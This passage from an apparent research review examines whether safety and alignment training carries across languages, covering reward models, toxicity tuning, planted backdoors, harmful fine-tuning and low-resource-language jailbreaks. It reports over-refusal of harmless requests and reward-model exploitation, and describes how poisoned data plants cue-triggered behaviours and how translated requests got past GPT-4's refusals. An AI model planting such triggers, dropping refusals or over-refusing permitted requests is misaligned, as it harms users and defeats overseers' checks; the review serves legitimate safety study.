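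The native reward models were no better, which needs explaining because in five of the six languages they agreed with held-out human ratings more often than any foreign model did. On German summaries, the German model agreed with the ratings about 71.0% of the time and the English model only about 62.2%, yet using the English model led to better German summaries.

Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models learn quirks of wording from their training language. If German raters happened to approve of many summaries containing a certain phrase, the German reward model would learn to score summaries with that phrase higher. A model writing in German could then raise its score by using the phrase, without writing a better summary. The English reward model has quirks too, but they concern English words, which seldom appear in German summaries. On this account, a reward model trained in the language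 it scores is more accurate on ordinary text but easier to exploit.

To test this, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model was native and 63% when it was foreign. The difference is in the expected direction but tiny. Word counts also capture legitimate differences between good and bad summaries, and the test used existing validation data, so it does not show that any model exploited the words.

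Wu and colleagues' other evidence is not much stronger. Foreign reward models beat native ones less often when the native reward model was the judge. Shared quirks would produce that pattern, but so would the native-steered model's having been optimized for that judge. The lower win rate with translated ratings also fits their explanation, but translation errors could account for it. If exploitation were serious, the models that drifted furthest from their starting point should have done worst, but they found no clear relationship between drift and win rate. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it.

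The study also leaves most of the question about safety training unanswered. Each task used a single model size, so the results can't show whether transfer improves with scale. The ratings were about quality, and a reward model that scores Turkish summaries accurately could still fail to give low scores to dangerous answers.

### English judgments and their translations

*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested 3-billion-parameter reward models, based on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, that were trained either on 86,000 English comparisons or on translations of them into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. The models had to pick the better of two answers in the target language, including on safety questions. For both base models and all four languages, the English-trained model had higher average accuracy than the one trained on the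 target language, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. On safety questions, the English-trained model was right 82.6% to 89.3% of the time and was again always more accurate, though sometimes by less than a point.

The paper therefore calls English "a *lingua franca*" for reward models. I would be cautious about this conclusion, including when choosing training data, because the paper's native-language models were trained on machine translations. The result may only mean that original text is better training data than translated text.

 

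A later paper, *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), avoids that problem. It compares a reward signal derived from an English-aligned model with a reward model trained on real multilingual preferences. The English-derived signal was more accurate on average across the languages tested. The evidence is modest because the comparison used only 100 pairs of answers per language, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the two reward signals differed in more than their language.

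Hong and colleagues also measured how closely the models' final-layer activity for the same passage in five languages aligned with a single direction. English training changed this alignment least from the base model, while Korean training increased it most. They conclude that a reward model transfers well when training preserves the base model's representations. This need not contradict the idea that sharing representations across languages helps transfer, because activity can also become similar across languages by losing detail.

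They then used the reward models to rank answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and trained it on the rankings with DPO. Training with the English reward model raised Qwen2.5's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 points, and worked at least as well as training with the native reward model in all four languages. The test measured general helpfulness, so it doesn't show whether training on the safety scores would have made the model safer.

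### Benchmarks and model size

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the standard test, translates about 2,900 English comparisons into 23 languages. Chat models prompted to act as judges scored an average of 3% lower in these languages than in English. The drop was more than 8% for models trained specifically to score answers and for models trained with DPO.

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score in 2024, at 83.5%, but a year later a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters and no reward training reached 84.5%. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters also outscores the models originally tested.

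Larger models usually scored higher on the benchmark. Llama 3.1 averaged 63.8% across the 23 languages in its 8-billion-parameter version and 75.5% in its 70-billion-parameter version. But a model that scores higher in every language doesn't necessarily transfer better from English to other languages. On safety questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 8.5 points lower in other languages than in English, while the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 4.8 points lower.

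*mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) provides a more useful comparison because it tests one model family at three sizes with different kinds of reward training. The R3 models learned from English data only, and the mR3 models learned from data in 72 languages. Both are versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before giving a verdict. The gaps below come from the unrounded scores.

| Reward training | Parameters | English accuracy | Accuracy in 23 other languages | Gap |
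|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3) | 4B | 88.0 | 84.5 | 3.5 |
| None (Qwen3) | 8B | 88.8 | 86.6 | 2.2 |
| None (Qwen3) | 14B | 89.7 | 88.5 | 1.3 |
| English only (R3) | 4B | 87.5 | 84.6 | 2.9 |
| English only (R3) | 8B | 88.8 | 85.9 | 2.9 |
| English only (R3) | 14B | 91.0 | 88.1 | 2.9 |
| 72 languages (mR3) | 4B | 89.7 | 87.6 | 2.1 |
| 72 languages (mR3) | 8B | 90.5 | 88.4 | 2.1 |
| 72 languages (mR3) | 14B | 90.8 | 89.2 | 1.6 |

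Without reward training, the gap shrinks steadily as the model grows, but with English-only training it doesn't shrink. At 14 billion parameters, English training raised accuracy by 1.3 points in English and lowered it by 0.4 points elsewhere, so the improvement did not carry over. At the two smaller sizes, it did not improve English accuracy, so there was no gain to carry over. The 14-billion-parameter R3 used a different recipe with fewer examples, so differences between sizes may not be due to size alone. Even so, the table suggests that larger models do better because of what they can do in other languages before reward training, not because the training transfers better.

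Training on English judgments can still help a model that starts with low accuracy in other languages. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), base models were 51% to 60% accurate on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations of English forum posts, which is close to guessing. Training on the English originals raised accuracy by 0 to 17 points.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found no steady trend between a judge's size and its consistency, meaning whether it gives the same verdict on the same answer in every language. The paper compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and on one dataset the 14-billion-parameter model was more consistent than the largest.

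### Languages with little text

The 23 languages in M-RewardBench are a favorable sample for reward models. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which uses the same languages to test image-and-text judges, notes that none of them counts as low-resource.

*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two reward models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on the Indian languages Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. On a dataset that pairs safe and unsafe answers, where guessing would be right half the time, the larger model was right 54.3% of the time in Bodo, 47.9% in Manipuri and 43.8% in Santali. It did noticeably better than chance only in Odia (62.5%), which has more text than the other three. Across three datasets and four languages, the larger model beat the smaller one in 5 of 12 comparisons, though the two also differed in training.

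In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a lesson in hotwiring cars. The larger reward model scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi. In Bodo, it scored the safe answer −3.64 and the unsafe answer −2.45. The formula for turning score differences into preferences converts this gap to a 77% chance that a person would prefer the unsafe answer. Best-of-*n* selection with this reward model would pick the unsafe answer, and reinforcement learning would make such answers more common.

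Ghosal and colleagues improved the reward model's accuracy by adding worked examples from related languages, such as Hindi, to its input. Accuracy in Santali rose from 43.8% to 67.9%. However, the component that chose the examples had been trained on labeled answers in the target language, so the improvement is not evidence that the reward model could already judge Santali answers.

Reward models can also favor one language over another. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that reward models gave the same content different scores in different languages, with English scoring lowest. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests that the direction of such biases depends on which language dominated pretraining. A constant bonus for Hindi, for example, matters when the model writing the answers can choose its language, since switching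 to Hindi would raise the score. It does no damage when all the candidate answers are in Hindi, because it leaves their order unchanged.

### Training the writing model in one language

In all the steering experiments so far, the writing model got feedback on answers it wrote in the target language, and the reward model's ability to judge is what transferred between languages. These experiments don't test whether a writing model that gets all its feedback in English would also behave better in Turkish, which is the question that matters for English-only safety training.

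In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) tested how well reasoning training in one language carries over to others. They used reinforcement learning to train nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on math and logic puzzles, in one of 11 languages at a time, and then tested them in 14. A program, not a reward model, checked the answers. On average, English training raised scores by 25.9 points in English, 21.8 in French and 17.3 in Swahili. The French gain was about 85% of the 25.6 points gained by training in French, while the Swahili gain was only 54% of the 32.2 points gained by training in Swahili.

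These models also got a bonus for reasoning in English. After training in a single language, they reasoned in English about 90% of the time even when the prompt was in a language they had not trained on. Much of what carried over may therefore have been English reasoning, with only the prompt in another language.

Model size made little difference. On easy math problems outside the training set, all nine models scored within about a percentage point of their training-language accuracy when tested in other languages. Some gains were too large to be new mathematical skill. The smallest Qwen3 base model's accuracy rose from about 6% to 59%, probably mostly because it learned how to present an answer, much as Haj Ahmed and colleagues found with reading comprehension.

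The damage from training also carried over to other languages. On hard math problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost an average of 15.7 points in the language it had trained on and 20.7 points in the others. Training on English prompts mostly prevented this loss. A developer would have missed the loss by testing only on the puzzles and underestimated it by testing only in the training language.

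## Instruction following, reduced toxicity and planted behaviors

Most of the behaviors developers want from a model, such as following instructions or avoiding insults, are harder to define and score than the answer to a math puzzle. Researchers have trained models on several of these behaviors in one or two languages and tested them in others. The results range from almost complete transfer to none. The languages in the model's pretraining text explain more of that range than the kind of behavior does.

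### Instructions in English and Korean

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as requests in ordinary language, so that it can also handle kinds of task it was not trained on. Measuring what developers lose by tuning mostly in English requires a comparison model tuned in the target language, and few languages have enough data for that.

Han, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the comparison for Korean in *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning*. They assembled 51 Korean datasets, wrote ten instructions for each, and took 62 English datasets from an existing collection. They tuned mT5, the multilingual Google family from the summarization experiments, on either the Korean or the English datasets, then tested it on seven kinds of task left out of the training, such as judging sentiment and summarizing. The table gives average scores.

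| Tuning | Korean tasks | English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 40.5 |
| In Korean | 51.3 | 48.1 |
| In English | 46.2 | 56.9 |
| In the other language, with test instructions rewritten to match | 51.8 | 54.1 |

On Korean tasks, tuning in English raised scores by 16.3 points and tuning in Korean raised them by 21.4, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over. Less than half carried over from Korean to English, where tuning in Korean raised scores by 7.6 points and tuning in English raised them by 16.4.

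For the last row, the researchers rewrote the test instructions in the language and style of the tuning data. The English-tuned model then slightly outscored the Korean-tuned one on Korean tasks, but its instructions were in English and only the text it worked on was in Korean. The result therefore shows that a model can apply what it learned in English to Korean text, not that it can follow Korean instructions. The English-tuned model's lead also depends on one kind of task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where it scored 55.4 and the Korean-tuned model scored 42.5. Across the other six kinds, the Korean-tuned model leads by 52.8 to 51.2. English instructions also lowered the score for Korean summaries from 21.9 to 17.3.

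Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 1.3, 3 and 13 billion parameters. Every tuned model improved with size, and on Korean tasks the English-tuned model with English instructions caught up with the Korean-tuned one at 13 billion. On English tasks, the Korean-tuned model still trailed at that size. The researchers suspect this is because the English collection has more language-understanding tasks, and most of the test tasks also require language understanding. If they are right, the same advantage helped the English-tuned model on Korean tasks, so its catching up is weaker evidence that transfer improves with size than it appears.

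### Less toxic text in 17 languages

A model that simply continues text will often follow an insult with another insult. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tried to stop this by training six models with DPO. They used only English data, consisting of 24,576 prompts, each with a preferred non-toxic continuation and a rejected toxic one.

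The test used about 1,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, each in 17 languages. Each model generated 25 short continuations of every prompt, and an automatic scorer rated their toxicity. A prompt counted as a failure if even one of the 25 continuations was toxic. The table shows the share of prompts that failed, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Parameters trained | Before | After | Reduction |
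|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | All | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | All | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | Under 2% | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Under 2% | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Under 2% | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% |
| Aya 23 (8B) | Under 2% | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% |

A model could also pass this test by writing nonsense. To check for this, Li and colleagues had another model judge how predictable the continuations were, and found them somewhat less predictable than before. This is partly to be expected if toxicity fell, because about 40% of the prompts already contain toxic words, and the most predictable continuation of such a prompt is more toxic text. The larger BLOOM's scores on knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages hardly changed. The reduction in toxicity therefore seems mostly real, but it may not hold for Yoruba or Zulu, because the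 toxicity scorer supports only languages with a fair amount of text.

The table can't show how model size affects transfer, because the researchers trained the two small models in full and the four larger ones through adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that leave the original ones fixed. When they also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM through adapters, it stayed more toxic than the fully trained version, so the training method accounts for at least part of the larger models' apparently weaker transfer. The averages also don't separate how well a model learned to avoid toxicity in English from how much of that carried over to other languages.

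The English-dominated Llama models improved at least as much as the multilingual Aya 23. This fits the earlier finding that Llama 3 shares grammatical features across languages about as much as Aya 23 does.

### How English training quiets Korean insults

Li and colleagues traced the effect in mGPT to particular neurons. Each layer has a block of 8,192 neurons, and each neuron adds a vector *av* to *x*, the list of numbers that represents the current token. The value vector *v* makes certain words more probable, and the activation *a* = σ(*k* · *x*) sets how much of *v* is added. The activation is large when *x* matches the neuron's key vector *k*. The function σ keeps strong matches and reduces weak matches to nearly zero.

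A neuron might have a key that matches an unfinished hostile sentence and a value that promotes obscenities. DPO on English examples can make the model less toxic by changing the parameters so that this neuron's activation drops. If a hostile Korean sentence produces an *x* that matches the same key, the activation drops there too, and the Korean text becomes less toxic.

To find such neurons, the researchers trained a simple classifier that used the model's last layer to recognize toxic English comments. They then picked the 100 value vectors closest in direction to the classifier's toxic direction, and kept those whose neurons were active on English prompts that provoke toxicity. This left 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons. Many of them promote related words in several languages. One promotes words for sex in languages including English, Spanish, Russian and Malay.

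Lowering the activations of these 36 neurons, without any training, reduced average toxicity over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the activations of four of them made the model complete "I want to" obscenely in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. The neurons were active on toxic prompts in many of the languages before DPO, and less active in all of them afterward.

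This is stronger evidence than most explanations of transfer have, because the researchers chose the neurons using only English and the intervention also worked in the other languages. The evidence is still incomplete, because at least ten of the 36 neurons promote words with no obvious toxic theme and all of these experiments used one small model. The researchers also did not show that DPO works only through these neurons.

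### Sentence retrieval as a predictor

The improvement in mGPT was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. If the explanation above is right, the training should carry over best to languages whose sentences produce activity similar to that of their English translations. Li and colleagues tested this with sentence retrieval on 200 translated toxic prompts. The correlation between retrieval accuracy and the reduction in toxicity was 0.73 for mGPT, 0.59 for the smaller BLOOM model, 0.66 for the larger one, and 0.78 for Llama 2.

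A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation between languages, but it doesn't show that similar activity causes the transfer. The languages with the highest retrieval accuracy were Germanic and Romance ones such as Swedish and Spanish, which resemble English in many ways. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the least text in mGPT's pretraining, and a model trained on little Korean text would probably do worse in Korean on any measure.

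One way to test this is to raise the similarity directly and see whether transfer improves. Liu and Niehues (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned the models in five languages to pick out details from spoken-style commands, such as the time in a request for an alarm, and tested them in other languages. Retrieval accuracy before fine-tuning again predicted how well the models did in a language, and ordinary fine-tuning barely changed it.

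Then they alternated this training with a second exercise, which pulled the middle-layer activity for a sentence toward that of its translation and away from that of other sentences. In Llama 3, average retrieval accuracy rose from 39.4% to 73.2%, but the average score in 15 languages without task examples rose only from 60.2 to 61.7. In the five languages covered by the second exercise, the average score rose from 51.7 to 55.5. Qwen2.5's scores improved similarly, although its average retrieval accuracy did not rise (20.9% before, 20.5% after).

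Making representations more similar seems to help, but a large increase in retrieval accuracy produced only a small increase in transfer. Some of the gain in transfer may have come from the extra training on text in the five covered languages. Much of the correlation therefore probably reflects the model's proficiency in each language.

### Behaviors tied to a cue

A planted behavior, or backdoor, is one that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular cue. Security researchers study backdoors because someone could plant one by tampering with a public dataset. Backdoors are also useful for studying transfer between languages. Almost no model would spontaneously name a particular defunct airline, so if a model starts doing so in Vietnamese after fine-tuning in Spanish, that training must be the reason.

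He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TUBA*, fine-tuned models on ordinary conversations in 12 languages and planted a behavior in only one or two of them. They then tested for the behavior in all 12, translating the cue into each language. The table shows results for the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model after training the behavior in Spanish and Indonesian, where it then appeared at least 99% of the time. The averages are for the other ten languages. BLOOM's pretraining text includes English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese, but not German, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Thai.

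| Planted behavior | Five languages in the pretraining text | Five languages outside it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed hostile sentence in English | 96.4% | 11.5% |
| A refusal in English | 99.6% | 39.8% |
| A refusal in the language of the prompt | 85.3% | 12.7% |
| Naming a particular company | 99.1% | 1.2% |

He and colleagues attribute the weak results in the right-hand column to the missing pretraining text, and the contrast is hard to explain otherwise. How closely the languages are related doesn't explain it, since the behavior passed from Spanish and Indonesian to Chinese almost every time but seldom to German, apart from refusals in English. The third row also shows that transfer is harder when the model has to produce the behavior in the new language instead of repeating something in English.

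The experiments with invented birthplaces raised the worry that harmless conversations in other languages could teach a model to refuse only in English. The training data used by He and colleagues had this structure, with a special response in two languages and only normal conversation in the other ten, yet the behavior spread. Further training on ordinary examples in all 12 languages reduced the average rate of in-language refusals only from 57.4% to 55.1%. At least in this model, ordinary examples did little to confine the behavior to the two languages in which it was taught. None of them contained the cue, so none contradicted the broader rule of giving the special response to the cue in any language.

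### Planted behaviors and model size

He and colleagues also planted the behaviors in BLOOM models with 560 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, and average success rose with model size. For in-language refusals, the largest model's average over the 12 languages was almost twice the smallest model's. The BLOOM models were pretrained on the same text, so this is some of the cleaner evidence that transfer grows with model size.

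However, the averages include the two training languages, which complicates the comparison. The largest model averaged 57.4% over all 12 languages but 49.0% over the ten where it was not trained on the behavior. The smallest must have averaged around 30% over the 12. If it had learned the behavior perfectly in Spanish and Indonesian, its average in the other ten would be 15% to 20%, and transfer would have grown about threefold with size. If it had learned the behavior less well, part of the growth would reflect better learning rather than better transfer.

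Results also varied between model families. Google's Gemma, with 7 billion parameters and mostly English pretraining text, averaged 95% in three of the four tests and beat BLOOM in all four. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, averaged under 12% for the hostile sentence and for refusals in English, and its rate was low even in the languages it was trained on for the test. Much of this was because the test counted only English outputs, while Llama 3 tended to produce the hostile sentence or the refusal in the language of the prompt. Its rate rose considerably when the researchers counted both, but it was still lower than the other models' rates.

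Among commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on in-language refusals in French had a success rate above 95% in European languages and above 80% in most Asian ones, but did poorly in Thai. GPT-4o averaged 99.5%. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so these results support a link with general ability more than with size. He et al. also report rates near 99% for GPT-4o across 26 languages. In that test, though, the instruction was in the training language, French or Chinese, and only the answer had to be in another language. The 95.7% rate for Yoruba after French training therefore shows that GPT-4o can refuse in Yoruba, but not that a Yoruba prompt would trigger the behavior.

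A later attempt to repeat the result in small models failed. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted a behavior in English or Chinese in three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In all 24 combinations of model, method and language, the behavior never appeared in a language without planted examples. They suggest that these models' languages are not aligned closely enough. But the behavior was often not learned well even in the training language. One model trained in English showed it in English only about 1% of the time, which left almost nothing to transfer. Chinese training worked better and still produced no transfer, so the result is some evidence that the behavior doesn't transfer in these models. Size alone can't explain this, because even the smallest BLOOM showed some transfer. Its average across languages was around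 30%, more than the 17% that two perfectly trained languages could contribute.

### Fine-tuning that weakens safety

Harmful fine-tuning trains a model that normally refuses dangerous requests to comply with them. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024), Poppi, Yong and colleagues did this to Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a small number of examples in one language at a time. Before training, Qwen2's attack success rate was between 0% and 9% in English, Italian, Chinese, Bengali and Arabic. After training in English alone, it was 50.8% in English, 50.2% in Italian, 48.6% in Chinese, 42.5% in Arabic and 40.0% in Bengali. The increase in Bengali, the smallest of the five, was about three fifths of the increase in English. The model kept its ability to answer exam questions in many languages, so it had not stopped refusing because of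 a general loss of ability.

To explain this, Poppi and colleagues multiplied each parameter's change by the slope of the training loss to estimate how much the change had contributed to the harmful answers in each language. They then compared the top 20% of parameters for each language. In the English-trained Qwen2, 90.5% of the top parameters for English were also in the Italian set, and 61.5% were in the Arabic set. Two random sets would share 20%, and a set for harmless English requests shared 36.2%.

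Copying only the shifted values of such a set of parameters into the original model brought back much of the harm in all five languages. Similar copying into a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Turkish raised the attack success rate in Turkish from 2.9% to 19.4%, even though the parameters had been found without using Turkish.

When Poppi and colleagues froze these parameters and repeated the harmful fine-tuning, the model became about as unsafe through changes to a completely different set. The safety training is therefore not located in these parameters. The model's refusals depend on something that changes to many parameters can disrupt, and disrupting it affects several languages together. The researchers tested only one size in each model family, so their results don't show whether this depends on model size.

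Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but its effects are much less uniform. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight languages and fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time. They tested each model on 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of its fine-tuning. For the smallest Gemma 3, fine-tuning in Hindi weakened English refusals more than fine-tuning in English did. The model's attack success rate in English rose from 30.2% to 76.8% after Hindi fine-tuning, compared with 65.5% after English fine-tuning.

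In other cases, fine-tuning had opposite effects on safety in English and in the fine-tuning language. After Hindi fine-tuning, the smallest Llama 3.2 model complied with more harmful requests in English (50.5%, up from 34.5%) and fewer in Hindi (13.7%, down from 23.0%). The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 mostly became safer in English after fine-tuning in other languages, but Portuguese fine-tuning made it comply with harmful requests four times as often in Portuguese, which a developer testing only in English would have missed.

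Changes were generally smaller in the models with 3 to 4 billion parameters than in those with 1 billion or fewer. This might mean larger models are more robust to this kind of damage, but it doesn't show that the damage carries over less between languages. The smallest model, a Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, also answered harmless requests less often, so its apparent gains in safety may just reflect a loss of ability.

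### Emergent misalignment

In the studies discussed so far, the unwanted behavior either resembled the training or came from a loss of refusals. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, training on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control experiment in which researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehavior disappeared. The model was evidently learning something about the character of whoever would write such code, as well as the code itself.

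The paper traces this to a few directions in the model's activations. These directions exist before any harmful fine-tuning, and four unrelated kinds of bad training data have them in common. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

If a model represents a malicious character in much the same way in every language, English training that strengthens the character should also affect the model's answers in Hindi. This prediction is based on the mechanism and on what models are known to share across languages. A measured rate of malicious answers in Hindi would be far better evidence. One could measure it by fine-tuning a model on insecure code with English comments, then asking it unrelated questions in several languages.

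The test would need careful controls, because emergent misalignment may be more fragile than the first reports suggested. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial properties of the training data. Once they controlled for answer length, the quick recovery that others had reported after a little corrective training mostly vanished. Translation also changes length, so a difference between English and Hindi could come from the translated data rather than the model's character.

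### Whether unwanted behaviors transfer more readily

Poppi and colleagues contrast their result with the finding by Shen and colleagues that English refusal training carried over poorly even to Chinese. But writing fewer insults, a change that developers want, spread to 17 languages, which counts against the view that bad behavior spreads between languages more easily than good behavior.

A more likely explanation is that harmful fine-tuning is easier than teaching a model to refuse. Qwen2 could already answer questions in Italian and Arabic, and it already refused dangerous ones in both. The English training only had to disable those refusals, and if they depend on something the languages share, disabling it once affects them all. A model that is learning to refuse must first be able to recognize harm in each language.

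He and colleagues' planted refusals allow a more direct comparison, since a refusal is the same act whether the developer wants it or not. In one version, BLOOM learned to refuse any request about sports, instead of requests containing a fixed phrase. This is closer to refusing harmful requests, because the refusal depends on what the request is about. After training in Spanish and Indonesian, BLOOM gave in-language refusals 71.7% of the time in the five other languages from its pretraining text and 12.0% of the time in the five outside it. With a fixed phrase, the rates were 85.3% and 12.7%. Refusals can therefore carry over well to other languages in the pretraining text, though somewhat less well when they depend on meaning, and they carry over poorly to languages outside it.

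The tests also differ in what they count as success. The attack success rate for a planted refusal covers only prompts with the cue, so a model that refused every request in Portuguese would get a perfect score. He and colleagues checked for side effects with standard multiple-choice benchmarks, which might not reveal over-refusal in conversation. Studies of refusal also often include languages such as Hausa and Igbo, while most languages in this section have far more text available.

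These differences could explain the whole contrast. A fair test would start with a model that neither refuses nor complies reliably, then train one copy to refuse a set of English requests and another to comply with them. It would compare the two copies in the same target languages, on both harmless and harmful requests.

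## Refusal failures in low-resource languages

Planted refusals seldom carried over to languages missing from a model's pretraining text. Ordinary safety training had a similar weakness. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages and gave them to GPT-4. People labeled each answer harmful, refused or unclear. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to under 1% of the requests in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu.

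### GPT-4 in 2023

The table shows seven of the 13 languages. The last column is the number of refusals divided by the total number of refusals and harmful answers, excluding unclear answers.

| Language | Harmful answers | Refusals | Unclear answers | Refusals as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 99% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 93% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 86% |
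| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 51% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 24% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 53% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 14% |

Yong and colleagues also give a combined rate of 79% for the four low-resource languages (Scots Gaelic, Zulu, Guarani and Hmong), counting a request as a success if GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of them. This is the rate for someone who tries all four languages, while someone who asks once in Zulu gets a harmful answer 53% of the time. If failures in the four languages were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840, or about 84%. The actual rate is a little lower because some requests tended to fail in several languages.

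About two thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. GPT-4 often named the language of the request or translated it into English instead of responding to it. Other unclear answers repeated phrases, made no sense or misread a word with two meanings. Yong and colleagues did not work out how much bad translations and GPT-4's weakness in the languages each contributed.

GPT-4's unclear responses make it look safer in Hmong than it was. The attack success rate in Hmong is roughly half that in Zulu, but GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests, the lowest share in any language tested. About six in seven of its clear responses in Hmong were harmful.

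Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, found much lower rates with the same version of GPT-4. Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages for the MultiJail dataset. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the requests in English, and to an average of 3.6% in high-resource languages, 4.1% in medium-resource ones and 10.2% in low-resource ones. For ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5, the rates in the same order were 0.6%, 4.3%, 11.3% and 14.9%.

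Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from how they define "low-resource". Deng and colleagues put Bengali in that group, along with Swahili and Javanese, because each makes up less than 0.1% of a large archive of web text. Yong and colleagues put Bengali in their middle group. The studies' results for Bengali are similar, with harmful answers to 12.7% and 13.3% of requests. Translation quality seems to matter less. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average rate of harmful answers rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%.

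ChatGPT's steady increase from high-resource to low-resource languages also depends on Bengali. Its rate there was 28.3%, so Swahili and Javanese averaged only about 8%, below the average for Arabic, Korean and Thai.

### Sixty languages in 2026

By October 2026 the gap had almost closed in some models but not in others. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports tests of open-weight models in 60 languages, using about 174,000 versions of 200 harmful requests. About 10,000 further versions were localized to mention a group, event or institution from the culture of the language's speakers. The tests also measured over-refusal, using harmless requests worded much like the harmful ones.

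The table gives attack success rates, except in the last column. Each model's name ends with its size in billions of parameters. "English, reworded" is the fairest comparison for the translated requests, because both went through the same rewording.

| Model | English, original | English, reworded | Translated | Localized | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
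| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |

Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B almost never gave harmful answers to translated requests. Even in Zulu, they did so only 1.2% and 3.1% of the time, respectively. The GPT-4 study used different requests and a different judge, but a fall from 53% is too large for those differences to explain.

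GPT-OSS-20B achieved this partly by refusing often. It refused 32% of the harmless requests in the first test and 45% in a second test, which was built from 500 other harmful requests in 44 languages. Its rate in English was about the same (36% in the first test), so the model refuses too much in general, not just in particular languages. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked a request as harmless. Qwen3.5-27B refused only 3.5% of the harmless requests in the first test, but 17% in the second.

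Olmo-3.1-32B is the clearest example of how misleading English results can be. It refused all 200 original requests in English but gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated ones. Harmful answers were much more common in Bengali (25.1%) and Albanian (25.8%) than in French (2.4%) and Spanish (2.5%).

Llama-3.3-70B shows the opposite pattern on average, with more failures in English than in other languages. But it did worse in several languages than in English, including Nepali (15.7%) and Yoruba (16.0%). A developer who saw only the averages might conclude that this model has no problem with low-resource languages.

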